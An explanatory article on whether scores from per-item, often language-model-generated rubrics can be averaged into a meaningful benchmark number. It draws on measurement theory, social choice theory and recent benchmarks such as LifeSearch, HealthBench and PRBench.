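# Can scores from per-item generated rubrics be averaged into a meaningful benchmark number?

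## How separate rubrics become one benchmark number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring an AI system's output on each one. If every item has one right answer, the rule can be an answer key, and the benchmark score is the percentage of items the system gets right. Multiple-choice exams and most mathematics tests work this way.

Much of the work that people now give to AI systems is open-ended, such as writing a market report or replying to a worried patient. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), a study of how to build rubrics, identifies two difficulties with such tasks: they often have several valid responses, and they lack an objective ground truth to check a response against. An evaluator could ask an expert or another language model for one overall mark. The common alternative is a rubric, an explicit list of criteria like those teachers use to mark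 essays.

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. Holistic rubrics yield a single judgement, analytic rubrics yield a mark for each dimension of quality, and atomic rubrics break quality into small statements that are each either true of the response or not. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives practical reasons for judging each criterion separately. A judge who decides one point at a time is less likely to let a good impression on that point affect the others, and evaluators can measure how far judges agree on each criterion.

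### One rubric for each item

A criterion can be general enough to apply to every item or so specific that it fits only one. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of each. The general criterion calls for all relevant clinical facts, while the specific one calls for guidance on the acetaminophen dose for a user who weighs 50 kg. A judge needs medical knowledge to apply the general criterion. The specific one leaves the judge much less to work out because its writer has already decided what a good answer must contain.

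A criterion about a 50 kg patient is useless on the next item, so every item needs its own list of criteria, called a per-item rubric. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical dialogues in the HealthBench benchmark. The work grows with the number of items, which is why developers have turned to language models to write the rubrics.

In some benchmarks, a model writes nearly all of the rubrics. *ABench* (Yang, Leng and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language test of whether systems hold to social values under pressure, gave the model Doubao-Seed-1.6 each question and an expert's reference answer. The model then chose the scoring dimensions and their weights, and people spot-checked the results. Other benchmarks involve experts more. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 406 simulated office tasks, used one model to draft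 the criteria and another to review them, while 71 domain experts proposed edits, merges and removals and rated each criterion's importance.

A generated rubric can name what to check without giving the correct answer. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a study of financial research tasks, compares rubrics generated by several methods with rubrics written by experts. The ordinary methods named between 47% and 95% of the experts' criteria, but the best of them gave the expected value, such as the correct figure, for only 32.5% to 46.4% of the criteria, depending on the benchmark. When that value is missing, the judge has to supply it, which is the problem specific criteria were meant to remove.

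### From verdicts to a score

*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark from a team at Tencent, shows the whole procedure. It tests "deep research" agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a report. Its 203 tasks, about half in Chinese and half in English, range from company research to everyday facts. Experts wrote the rubrics, but the arithmetic would be the same if a model had written them.

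The experts started with 4,014 criteria, about 20 per item, and gave each a weight between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1, for its importance within the task. About 40% of the criteria name a particular number, event or document. The guidelines illustrate this style with an invented subscription plan. To pass, a report has to state that the plan cost 20 US dollars a month on a named date. The guidelines warn against wording such as "be accurate and detailed".

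A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then reads the question, the report and one criterion, and returns pass or fail with a short reason. It is not given the criterion's numerical weight and cannot award partial credit. For example, one report on the software tool Dify correctly listed the two ways a workflow can start but did not say that they are mutually exclusive, so it failed that criterion.

The item score is the share of the item's total weight that the response earned:

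s = Σ(w · y) / Σw

Here, w is a criterion's weight, y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and both sums cover all the item's criteria. Some benchmarks also subtract penalties and set negative results to zero. The Dify report passed 14 of its 18 criteria, or 78% by a simple count. Its item score was 60.38% because the four criteria it failed carried nearly 40% of the weight.

Finally, Wang and colleagues average the item scores, counting every item equally regardless of the length of its rubric. A criterion's effect on the total therefore depends on the other criteria in its rubric. If the criteria are equally weighted, each one decides a tenth of the item score in a rubric of ten, but only a twenty-fifth in a rubric of 25. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 63.4% and Claude Opus 5 second with 56.1%. The other ten systems scored below 50%.

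This recipe is common. Rao and Callison-Burch note that ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research, uses the same weighted share under the name "coverage score". *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) applies the recipe to patches (proposed changes to a program's code). An AI agent explores the software project and writes the weighted criteria, at a median cost of about $0.25 per task.

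Scores can also be combined in other ways, and the choice can change which system ranks first. Wei and colleagues total their verdicts in two ways. When a task counts only if the system meets every required criterion, Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-5.6 Terra by 50.7% to 39.4%. When each task contributes its weighted share of criteria met, Terra leads by 76.1 to 67.5.

### A small example

Suppose a benchmark has just two items, each with ten criteria of equal weight, and two systems take it.

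| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.60 |
| System B | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.55 |

System A scores 0.8 on item 1 and 0.4 on item 2, for an average of 0.60. System B scores 0.6 and 0.5, for an average of 0.55. With ten criteria per item, A is two criteria ahead on item 1 and one behind on item 2, so it leads by one criterion in twenty. Averaging treats a criterion on item 1 as worth exactly as much as a criterion on item 2, but nothing in how the two rubrics were generated guarantees that.

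### What a reader may conclude from 0.60 and 0.55

People base at least four kinds of claim on numbers like these, often more than one in the same sentence, and evidence for one kind may not support another.

A claim about level, such as "system A does 60% of what these tasks require", holds only if the criteria cover the requirements, the weights are sensible and the verdicts are right. Gerek and colleagues interpret a score of 0.8 as an estimate that the patch satisfies 80% of the weighted requirements sampled for that task, not as a probability of passing tests or a percentage of the task completed. They also scored 500 reference patches, which came with the benchmark and pass its tests. The mean was 0.814, and only 59 patches met every criterion. Reading 0.8 as "a fifth of the work is missing" would be wrong for many of these patches. LifeSearch's annotators tightened tasks that had turned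 out too easy, so the 63.4% at the top of its table partly reflects how strict they decided to be.

A claim about difference, such as "A is better by five points," requires a point to represent the same amount of quality wherever a system earns it. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* that the product averaged 59.0 on the benchmark HealthBench Professional, while responses written by physicians averaged 43.7. The two averages do not establish whether this 15.3-point gap is a large or a modest clinical difference.

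The article's headline ranks the systems without giving the size of the gap. That is a weaker claim, but the order still has to stay the same when the items or the judge change. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran ResearcherBench with two different judges, both placed Google's Gemini DeepResearch above OpenAI's DeepResearch. The gap was statistically significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219). Wang and colleagues had annotators rank the reports of seven systems on 30 tasks, and the annotators' order closely matched their benchmark's, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical orders. That is decent evidence for the ranking of those seven systems, but not for the winner's score of 63.4%, because the order would be the same if every score were 20 points lower.

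The remaining claim is that system A has improved since the spring. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes GPT-5.5 Instant, from May 2026, as substantially better on the company's health evaluations than GPT-5.3 Instant, from March. Such a comparison needs the same items, criteria and judge on both dates, or a tested way to convert one set of scores into the other. Gerek and colleagues say that raw scores are comparable only under the same rubric. When they regenerated rubrics, the score of an unchanged patch moved by about 0.11 on average, more than twice A's lead over B.

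### Reliability and validity

Measurement specialists have two terms for what can go wrong. The Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026) explains both for readers who work with AI benchmarks.

A score is reliable if measuring the same system again would give the same number. The chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not accurate. A thermometer whose readings vary at random is useless, and a score likewise has to be reliable before it can support any claim about a system.

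How reliable a score looks depends on what the evaluators repeat. Wang and colleagues ran every agent three times. GPT-5.6 Sol's score had a standard deviation of 0.27 points across the runs, much smaller than its lead of more than seven points. Lower in the table, Hy4 Preview is about half a point above GLM-5.3, with standard deviations of 0.86 and 1.20 respectively, so three more runs could easily swap them. These standard deviations cover only variation in the agents' work, because the rubrics and judge stayed fixed throughout. They don't measure how much the scores would change with different rubrics or a different judge.

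Validity concerns whether evidence and theory support what someone wants to conclude from a score. The chapter *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs. Its items come from a popular tutorial site, and the top systems are the ones that had the site in their training data. The scores are repeatable, but they measure memory, so they don't support the conclusion that these systems can code. The LifeSearch judge trials provide a real example on a smaller scale. Gemini 3.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, gave the same verdict three times in a row on 99.0% of the criteria but agreed with the human experts on only 75.6%.

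On this view, validity belongs to the conclusion, not the benchmark, so the same score can validly support a modest claim but not an ambitious one. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) argues that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the evaluators measured. The claim that system A met 60% of these criteria according to this judge needs little evidence beyond the verdicts themselves, while the claim that A is a good researcher needs much more.

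Gerek and colleagues report which claims about their own score are supported by evidence. They checked the score against pass-or-fail software tests on patches from fifteen systems. The tests supported the order of patches within a task, since those that passed mostly scored above those that failed. Ranking the systems by the scores of their failing patches gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how many tasks they solved. They list the distances between scores as not established, because pass-or-fail results can confirm that higher scores go with better code but not whether 0.7 is more accurate than 0.6.

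## When scores on different scales can be averaged

An average lets a gain on one item make up for a loss on another, so it depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. In the mid-twentieth century, measurement theorists worked out when averaging makes sense, and their conditions apply directly to per-item rubrics.

### Stevens's four kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. After seven years its members still disagreed, mostly about the meaning of "measurement". Their test case was a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to build. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that there are several kinds of measurement and that each supports different statistics. The kinds differ in how much one can change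 the numbers and still use them for their purpose.

| Scale | Example | Permitted changes | Statistics it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any one-to-one swap | Counts, the most common value |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Mean, standard deviation |
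| Ratio | Length, weight | Multiplying by a positive constant | All of these, and ratios |

Celsius and Fahrenheit are both interval scales. A day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C, because the same two days are at 68 °F and 50 °F.

Stevens writes that, strictly, nobody should take the mean of numbers on an ordinal scale. He softens the rule because doing so often gives fruitful results and a ban would probably serve no good purpose. Such a mean is in error to the extent that the steps between the numbers are unequal. This is more useful for benchmarks than a ban because it directs attention to how unequal the steps are.

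An item score is meaningful as a count, such as 8 of 10 criteria met. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, class counting as an absolute scale, which permits no rescaling because nobody chooses the unit or the zero. Reading 0.8 as an amount of quality is a problem, because another sensible rubric for the same item might give the same response 0.7 or 0.5, and nothing makes one of these the true amount. If we know only that better responses score higher, the score is ordinal, like the hardness of minerals.

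### Statements that survive rescaling

In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) turned the idea of permitted changes into a test, under which a numerical statement is meaningful if no permitted rescaling can change whether it is true. Stevens never states the test, but his treatment of scales implies it, as the measurement theorist Fred Roberts points out in a passage quoted in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*. "Meaningless" here means only that the statement's truth depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

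The claim that today's highest temperature was 1.10 times yesterday's is true if the readings were 110 and 100 °F. In Celsius the same readings are 43.3 and 37.8, a ratio of 1.15, so the claim fails the test.

The test applies to whole statements, not to operations such as adding. On an interval scale, "January was warmer on average than February" passes, because changing the scale multiplies both means by the same positive number and adds the same constant, so the warmer month stays warmer. "Monday's and Tuesday's temperatures add up to more than Wednesday's" fails. It is true if the readings are 1, 2 and 2, but false on a scale whose zero is one degree higher, where they become 0, 1 and 1.

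Comparing months works because every reading is on the same scale. A benchmark with per-item rubrics is more like a month in which each day has its own thermometer, marked in its own degrees. Suppes and Zinnes also cover this case, using the claim that height plus weight comes to the same total for everyone in a group. The claim is meaningless if one can stretch the two scales independently, for instance by switching from pounds to kilograms while leaving height in inches, but it is meaningful if the scales can only shift up or down.

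### How separate scales can come to share a unit

The discussion so far assumes that the type of scale is known. David Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Amos Tversky explain how to establish it in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), the standard work on what they call the representational theory. Under this theory, anyone who assigns numbers has to show that the arithmetic corresponds to something observable. For length, people can lay rods end to end, and the number for the joined rod is the sum of the numbers for its parts. Copies of one short rod then give equal units, like the marks on a ruler.

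Test scores don't meet this standard. Luce and Suppes, summarising the theory three decades later, exclude ability and achievement testing because it counts correct answers without axioms that tie the count to an attribute. A count of rubric criteria met also lacks such axioms when it is read as an amount of quality.

Measurement theory has another method, additive conjoint measurement, for things such as responses that vary in several respects and can't be laid end to end. People compare whole combinations, such as a large reward after a long delay against a small reward now. If their comparisons satisfy certain conditions, each factor can be given a numerical scale so that adding the values reproduces people's ranking. A central condition, independence, is that when two combinations have the same level of a factor, changing that shared level must not change how people rank them.

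The resulting scales have separate zeros but a common unit, which is what an average needs. If f and g are the scales for two factors, then r·f + s and r·g + t work equally well, where s and t can be any numbers but r must be the same positive number in both.

For a benchmark, this would mean asking people to choose between bundles of responses, such as a strong answer to item 1 with a weak answer to item 2, or a weak answer to item 1 with a strong answer to item 2. Enough consistent choices would determine how many points on item 2 make up for losing one point on item 1. The usual method of writing a rubric for each item, judging responses against it and averaging the scores doesn't include such comparisons. Numerical weights set by experts don't replace them if, as in LifeSearch, the weights only express how important a criterion is within its own task.

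### A shorter rubric reverses the ranking

In the earlier two-item example, system A led system B by 0.60 to 0.55, although A met only four of the ten criteria on item 2 and B met five. Suppose the language model had instead written four criteria for item 2, and A met one and B met two.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 8 of 10 | 1 of 4 | 0.525 |
| System B | 6 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 0.55 |

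B now has the higher average, even though the responses are the same, A is still better on item 1, and B is still better on item 2.

This can happen even when both rubrics are free of mistakes. Suppose that in the longer version both systems meet four of the ten criteria, only B meets a fifth, and neither meets the other five. The short version keeps one criterion that both meet, the one that only B meets, and two that neither meets. The six missing criteria don't distinguish the systems, but removing them increases B's lead from a tenth of the item to a quarter, which is more than A's lead of two tenths on item 1.

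### What rescaling does to a lead

The example is one case of a general rule. Let A and B take n items, and let d_i be A's score minus B's score on item i. A's lead on the benchmark is the average of these differences:

D = (1/n) Σ d_i

Now rescale each item separately, replacing every score x on item i with a_i·x + b_i, where a_i is positive. The difference on the item becomes

(a_i·A_i + b_i) − (a_i·B_i + b_i) = a_i·d_i

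and the new lead is

D′ = (1/n) Σ a_i·d_i

The units a_i remain after the shifts b_i cancel. In the example, the short rubric for item 2 has a = 2.5 and b = −0.75, which turns 0.4 into 0.25 and leaves 0.5 at 0.5. A's lead becomes (0.2 − 2.5 × 0.1)/2 = −0.025, which puts A behind.

A shift therefore doesn't affect a comparison if all systems are scored with the same rubrics. For example, replacing a criterion that every system meets with one that every system fails lowers all scores on that item equally, so the differences between systems stay the same. If A and B are scored with different rubrics, the shifts no longer cancel, and part of the apparent lead comes from the shifts.

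An item's units change when its rubric gains criteria that don't separate the systems. If a rubric has k equally weighted criteria and gains m more of the same weight that all the systems meet, or that all of them fail, every gap between systems on that item shrinks to k/(k + m) of its former size. A language model that pads one rubric with easy requirements and keeps the next one short therefore changes the relative units of the two items, even though no one has decided that one matters more.

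A stays ahead of B under every choice of units only if A is at least as good on every item and better on at least one, so that no term in the sum of score differences is negative. If B is better on even one item, a large enough unit for that item puts B ahead. This holds even if scores must stay between 0 and 1, because shrinking the units of all the other items has the same effect. When two systems are competitive, one will rarely match or beat the other on every one of hundreds of items.

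A weaker guarantee is available if the units don't differ too much. If P is the sum of A's leads on the items where A is ahead, and N is the sum of B's leads on the rest, A stays ahead as long as the largest unit is less than P/N times the smallest. In the example, P/N is 0.2/0.1 = 2, and a unit of 2.5 was enough to reverse the order. On a benchmark of 100 items where P is 12 and N is 7, A leads by five points, but units that differ by a factor of 1.8 could erase the lead.

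That is the worst case, in which the large units all fall on the items that B wins. The new lead can also be written as

D′ = ā·D + cov(a, d)

where ā is the average unit and cov(a, d) is the covariance, across items, between an item's unit and A's lead on it. If the units have nothing to do with which system is ahead, the covariance will be close to zero on a large benchmark, and A keeps its lead. Much of the practical case for averaging rests on this.

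Units may well vary with the type of item. If a model tends to write short rubrics for factual questions and long ones for reports, a system that is good at factual questions may gain an advantage in the average. Adding more items of the same two types doesn't remove this advantage, because the covariance stays the same.

Linear rescaling is also a milder change than switching to a new rubric, which can stretch the top of the range while squeezing the bottom, or reverse the order of two responses to the same item.

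### Spread as a hidden weight

A benchmark that averages its item scores appears to give every item equal influence. For the ranking, an item's influence depends on how widely the systems' scores on it spread. Write m_i for the mean score on item i, σ_i for the standard deviation across systems, and z_i for a system's standing on the item, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A system's score is then m_i + σ_i·z_i, and A's lead is

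D = (1/n) Σ σ_i·(z_i(A) − z_i(B))

The spread σ_i acts as a weight on item i. If systems range from 0.1 to 0.9 on one item and from 0.45 to 0.55 on another, moving from last place to first on the first item raises a system's average eight times as much as doing so on the second. An item on which all systems get the same score shifts every average equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

A wide spread in an item's scores may be a good reason for the item to count more, if it separates strong work from weak. But the spread may equally come from a short rubric, or from one heavily weighted criterion that half the systems happen to miss, and these cases can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

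One remedy is to divide each item's scores by their spread before averaging, which removes any linear difference between rubrics. But an item on which the systems score almost the same then counts as much as any other, even if the small gaps come from mistaken verdicts. The result also depends on which systems are included, since adding one very weak system changes the spreads. With only two systems, every item becomes a win of the same size, so A and B tie.

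The problem was easier to see in older language benchmarks, which averaged tasks scored with different metrics. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three systems and six tasks. One task has scores between 10 and 15, while four of the others have scores below 3. The large numbers determine the totals, and adding up ranks instead reverses the order of all three systems. The problem is harder to see with rubric scores because they all run from 0 to 1, but sharing endpoints doesn't give them a common unit, as the short rubric for item 2 shows.

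In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) recalculated the leaderboards of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks, with the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) and the harmonic mean. Both penalise very low scores more than the ordinary average does. The human baseline rose from 16th place to first on GLUE and from third to first on SuperGLUE. The order stayed the same on two multilingual benchmarks, XTREME and XGLUE.

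The geometric mean preserves the ranking when only the units differ, because multiplying the scores on an item by a_i multiplies every system's geometric mean by the same factor. But adding a constant to every system's score on an item can change the ranking, which can't happen with the arithmetic mean, and a single item score of zero makes a system's benchmark score zero. The order in the two-system example also still reverses, since A's geometric mean falls from 0.57 to 0.45 under the short rubric while B's stays at 0.55.

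### Items as voters

Economists met the same difficulty when they asked how a society should choose between policies. Utilitarianism, one old answer, adds up how much each person would gain or lose. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) describe ordinary benchmark averaging as an implicit form of this rule, with tasks replacing people and systems replacing policies. They point out that adding gains and losses assumes that these exist as quantities and can be compared between people. It also assumes that one person's gain makes up for another's loss, which a benchmark's users may not accept if they need a system without serious weaknesses.

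In the 1970s and early 1980s, Amartya Sen, Kevin Roberts and other economists worked out how comparable people's utilities must be for each rule that combines them. Ranking options by total utility requires a common unit but not a common zero. This matches the result for rubrics, where shifting an item's scale doesn't affect the difference between two models' averages, but changing its unit can.

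If there is no common unit, one might still hope to combine the rankings that the items give. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950 limits this. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, restate it for benchmarks that combine several metrics, and it applies equally to items. Suppose there are at least three systems and two items, and the items may rank the systems in any way whatever. No rule that turns the items' rankings into one consistent overall ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

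- If every item places A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each item orders those two, and not on where other systems come.
- No single item dictates the result regardless of the others.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages because they use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Sen showed in 1970 that sizes don't help if every person's utility has its own zero and unit. With rubrics, a straight-line rescaling can turn any two different scores on an item into any other two in the same order. If a comparison of A and B can use only their scores, the only reliable information left is which did better on each item, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

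### Adding ranks instead of scores

Rank aggregation discards the sizes of the scores and keeps only the order of the systems on each item. The simplest method, the Borda count, ranks the systems on each item, adds up each system's ranks, and places the system with the lowest total first.

For each possible order of the systems, the Kemeny method counts how many times an item ranks a pair the other way round, and it picks the order with the fewest such disagreements. If one system beats each of the others on a majority of items, the Kemeny order places it first. The number of possible orders grows very fast with the number of systems, and the twelve systems in LifeSearch have about 479 million. Finding the Kemeny order is NP-hard in general, so Colombo and colleagues use the Borda count as an approximation.

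Rescaling the scores doesn't change either method's result if it keeps the order of the systems on each item. In the two-system example, A wins item 1 and B wins item 2 under both the long and the short rubric, so they tie under both. The ranking no longer reverses, but neither method identifies a better system.

Rank methods ignore the size of each win. On a benchmark of 100 items with ten criteria each, B could be ahead by one criterion on 51 items and A by six criteria on the other 49. A's average would be about 24 points higher, yet both Borda and Kemeny would put B first. If some of B's wins depend on a doubtful verdict, the rank-based order is less trustworthy than the order by average.

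Borda also breaks Arrow's second condition, so a new entrant can change the order of two systems whose responses are unchanged. To measure how often this happens, Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems from a leaderboard, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an addition changed the existing order. Over 50 repetitions, Borda rankings changed about eight times per run on GLUE, with 30 systems, and about five times on SuperGLUE, with 22. Rankings by ordinary average never changed, because each system's average doesn't depend on the others.

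The choice of method mattered a good deal on these older benchmarks. Rofin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.41 (1 means identical orders) between the Borda and average rankings on GLUE. Colombo and colleagues had found 0.92 with 105 GLUE systems, so the disagreement depends heavily on which systems are compared. Colombo and colleagues also ranked systems on every instance and added up the ranks. On nine text-generation datasets, the resulting order was almost unrelated to the average ranking, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.23. Those datasets mixed metrics with very different ranges, so the figures probably overstate how much the choice of method would matter for rubric scores.

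Ranks are also useful when some systems have no scores for part of a benchmark. In *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) consider every complete ranking of the systems that agrees with the results available for a task. They fill in the missing comparisons using the share of those rankings in which one system beats another, then apply the Borda count.

### When rankings fit together

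Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings. Real rankings are less varied, and Gordienko and colleagues ask when real rankings have enough structure for simple majority voting to work. In their study, each metric, such as accuracy, response time or output length, counts as one vote, and A ranks above B if more metrics favor A.

Their main data come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with older models such as GPT-4. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. These majority results form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them. A search over sets of three metrics found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging ranks avoids cycles, but in 44 subjects adding a new model could change the order of the existing ones. In world history,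 adding the weak model Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5.

Any one of three patterns rules out cycles and satisfies Arrow's other conditions, but the proofs for two of them require an odd number of voters.

Rankings are single-peaked if the systems can be placed on a line so that each voter has a favourite spot and likes systems less the further they are from it. With rubrics, the line might run from terse to exhaustive responses, with some items favouring brevity and others detail. Rankings are group-separable if every set of systems can be split into two parts so that each voter ranks one part entirely above the other, though voters may differ on which part they put on top. In the third pattern, near-agreement, any two voters disagree about at most one pair of systems.

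Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and at least one pattern held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of them. Single-peakedness held in all subjects for 99.0% of combinations when the metrics were all versions of accuracy, and for 33.1% when they included time or length. The patterns are sufficient but not necessary for majority voting to give a consistent ranking. It gave one in 93.65% of the individual cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

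These results are encouraging for benchmarks whose items mostly measure the same thing, but findings from a handful of metrics may not hold for hundreds of items with their own rubrics. One item with an unusual order can break single-peakedness, and near-agreement between every pair of 203 items would be remarkable. The patterns also became rarer in the study as the number of models grew.

When the patterns fail, Gordienko and colleagues also recommend checking directly whether the majority results form a consistent ranking. If they don't, the evaluator can look for one system that beats all the others. If there isn't one, the evaluator can report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members each beat every system outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning data, only four fitted one of the patterns, but 40 gave a consistent ranking. Another 21 had a single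 system that beat the rest, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

An evaluator could apply the same steps to item scores from generated rubrics, and unequal units would not affect the result. The order on each item would still have to be right, and a lead of one criterion would count as much as a larger lead.

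## The average as a share of requirements met

Unequal units are a serious problem for anyone who reads a benchmark score as an amount of quality. They can avoid much of this problem by reading the score as an index that gives only the average share of the listed requirements that a system met.

A consumer price index is a comparable average. A statistics office chooses a basket of goods, weights each item by how much households spend on it, and calculates how the cost of the basket has changed. Bread and train tickets share no hidden property that the index measures. People still use the index because they know what is in the basket and care what it costs.

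A hospital might likewise want answers that give the right dose, mention the side effects and explain when to see a doctor. It can count how many of these requirements a system meets, and the count doesn't depend on whether the system has some general medical ability.

### Indexes and latent traits

Psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, has two models of how a total relates to its parts. In a reflective model, the parts are effects of something unobserved. A pupil's skill at arithmetic influences every answer on an arithmetic test, so the result on question j is

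y_j = λ_j·θ + e_j

where θ is the pupil's skill, λ_j is how strongly the question depends on it, and e_j is everything else that affects the answer. In a formative model, the parts make up the total:

I = Σ w_j·y_j

The usual example is socioeconomic status, which researchers build from education, income and occupation. Losing a job lowers a person's status, but people don't lose their jobs because their status fell first.

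The two models need different evidence. Scores on questions that reflect the same skill should correlate, and a test designer can swap one good question for another without changing what the test measures. The parts of a formative index may be unrelated, so weak correlations between them don't count against it. But dropping a part changes what the index measures, as dropping income would change what socioeconomic status means.

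Many rubrics look formative. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) contains 282 questions that patients and carers sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. One person asks how doctors can confirm that cancer has spread to the liver after an inconclusive biopsy. The rubric gives 10 points for stating that a biopsy of the suspected site is the gold standard, 5 for adding that a repeat biopsy may be necessary, and 10 for suggesting a talk with the oncologist. A system might always suggest talking to the oncologist but often get the biopsy advice wrong. The patient needs both pieces of advice, so it makes sense to count both whether or not they correlate.

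If a reflective test has badly chosen weights, a better design can still get closer to the same θ. An index doesn't estimate an underlying quantity, so a different recipe produces a different number with a different meaning. Britain's Retail Prices Index tends to show higher inflation than its Consumer Prices Index partly because the two combine prices with different kinds of average. A benchmark's recipe involves several such choices, and each needs a reason based on what the benchmark's users want to know.

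### Counting items or counting criteria

When every item counts equally, as in LifeSearch, a criterion in a rubric of four has five times the weight of one in a rubric of 20, provided that the criteria within each rubric are equally weighted. The alternative is to pool the criteria from all the items and divide the number met by the total. The two methods can disagree about which system is better:

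| | Short rubric | Long rubric | Average of item scores | Pooled criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 of 4 | 5 of 20 | 0.63 | 9 of 24 (0.38) |
| System B | 1 of 4 | 15 of 20 | 0.50 | 16 of 24 (0.67) |

Only the pooled figure is literally the share of requirements met. The usual benchmark score averages the items' shares. The best reason to prefer it is that each item represents one person's request, and that person needs a good answer whether it takes four statements or 20. This reasoning works well for a set of patients' questions. It works less well if one item is a quick factual query and another is a week's work, or if rubric lengths only reflect how many requirements the language model tends to write.

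HealthBench also averages by item. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang et al., 2026) gives the formula and notes that each conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) averages the same way over 1,100 questions about finance and law. Its rubrics have 10 to 30 criteria, so if the criteria were weighted equally, one in the shortest rubric would count three times as much as one in the longest.

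Making all rubrics the same length can also remove the choice between averaging by item and pooling the criteria. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) give each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases exactly 30 equally weighted criteria, so both methods produce the same number. They settled on 30 after a pilot in which most cases needed between 28 and 32. Shorter lists missed core content, and longer ones spread the assessment over minor details.

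A fixed length doesn't make the criteria equally important, though. Simpler cases get a larger proportion of criteria that recur across many cases, such as those on communication and safety. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious each error is, and they leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

### Penalties and their wording

HealthBench and PRBench do have penalties. Their criteria carry weights from −10 to +10, and a criterion with a negative weight describes a fault. The item score divides the net points by the positive points alone:

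s = Σ(w·y) / P

Here P is the total of the positive weights, and y is 1 if the criterion describes the response and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a rubric has two positive criteria worth 5 points each and a penalty of 10 for recommending an unsafe dose. A response that meets one positive criterion and recommends the unsafe dose scores (5 − 10)/10 = −0.5. If a positive criterion worth 10 points, "avoids recommending an unsafe dose", replaces the penalty, the same response earns 5 of 20 points, or 0.25, although the judge has found the same strengths and faults.

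If N is the total size of the penalties, rewording all of them from "makes the error" to "avoids the error" changes an item score from s to (P·s + N)/(P + N). This linear rescaling shrinks the gaps between systems on the item to P/(P + N) of their former size, which is a half in the example. The rubric writer has then halved the item's influence on the comparison between systems, probably without noticing.

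Akyürek and colleagues offer a second formula that removes this effect. It subtracts the lowest score the rubric allows, −N, from both the points earned and the points available:

s̃ = (Σ(w·y) + N) / (P + N)

With the original wording, the response scores (−5 + 10)/(10 + 10) = 0.25. With the new wording there are no penalties, so N is zero, P is 20 and the score is again 0.25.

They give two main reasons for the formula. It makes scores more comparable across rubrics with different numbers and sizes of penalties, and it stops writers from lowering the average just by adding penalties or turning positive criteria into negative ones. They use it to compare systems by category, such as financial accuracy, because an item may have only penalties in a category, which leaves the ordinary formula with no positive points to divide by. Their headline scores still use the ordinary formula. To limit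 the wording problem there, they tell writers to describe the presence of a good or bad feature, not its absence.

With this normalisation, an empty response scores 10/20 in the example because it commits no errors, whereas the ordinary formula gives it zero. That score is correct if "avoids an unsafe dose" is a requirement like any other, but it would mislead a user who wants to know how much useful content a system supplies.

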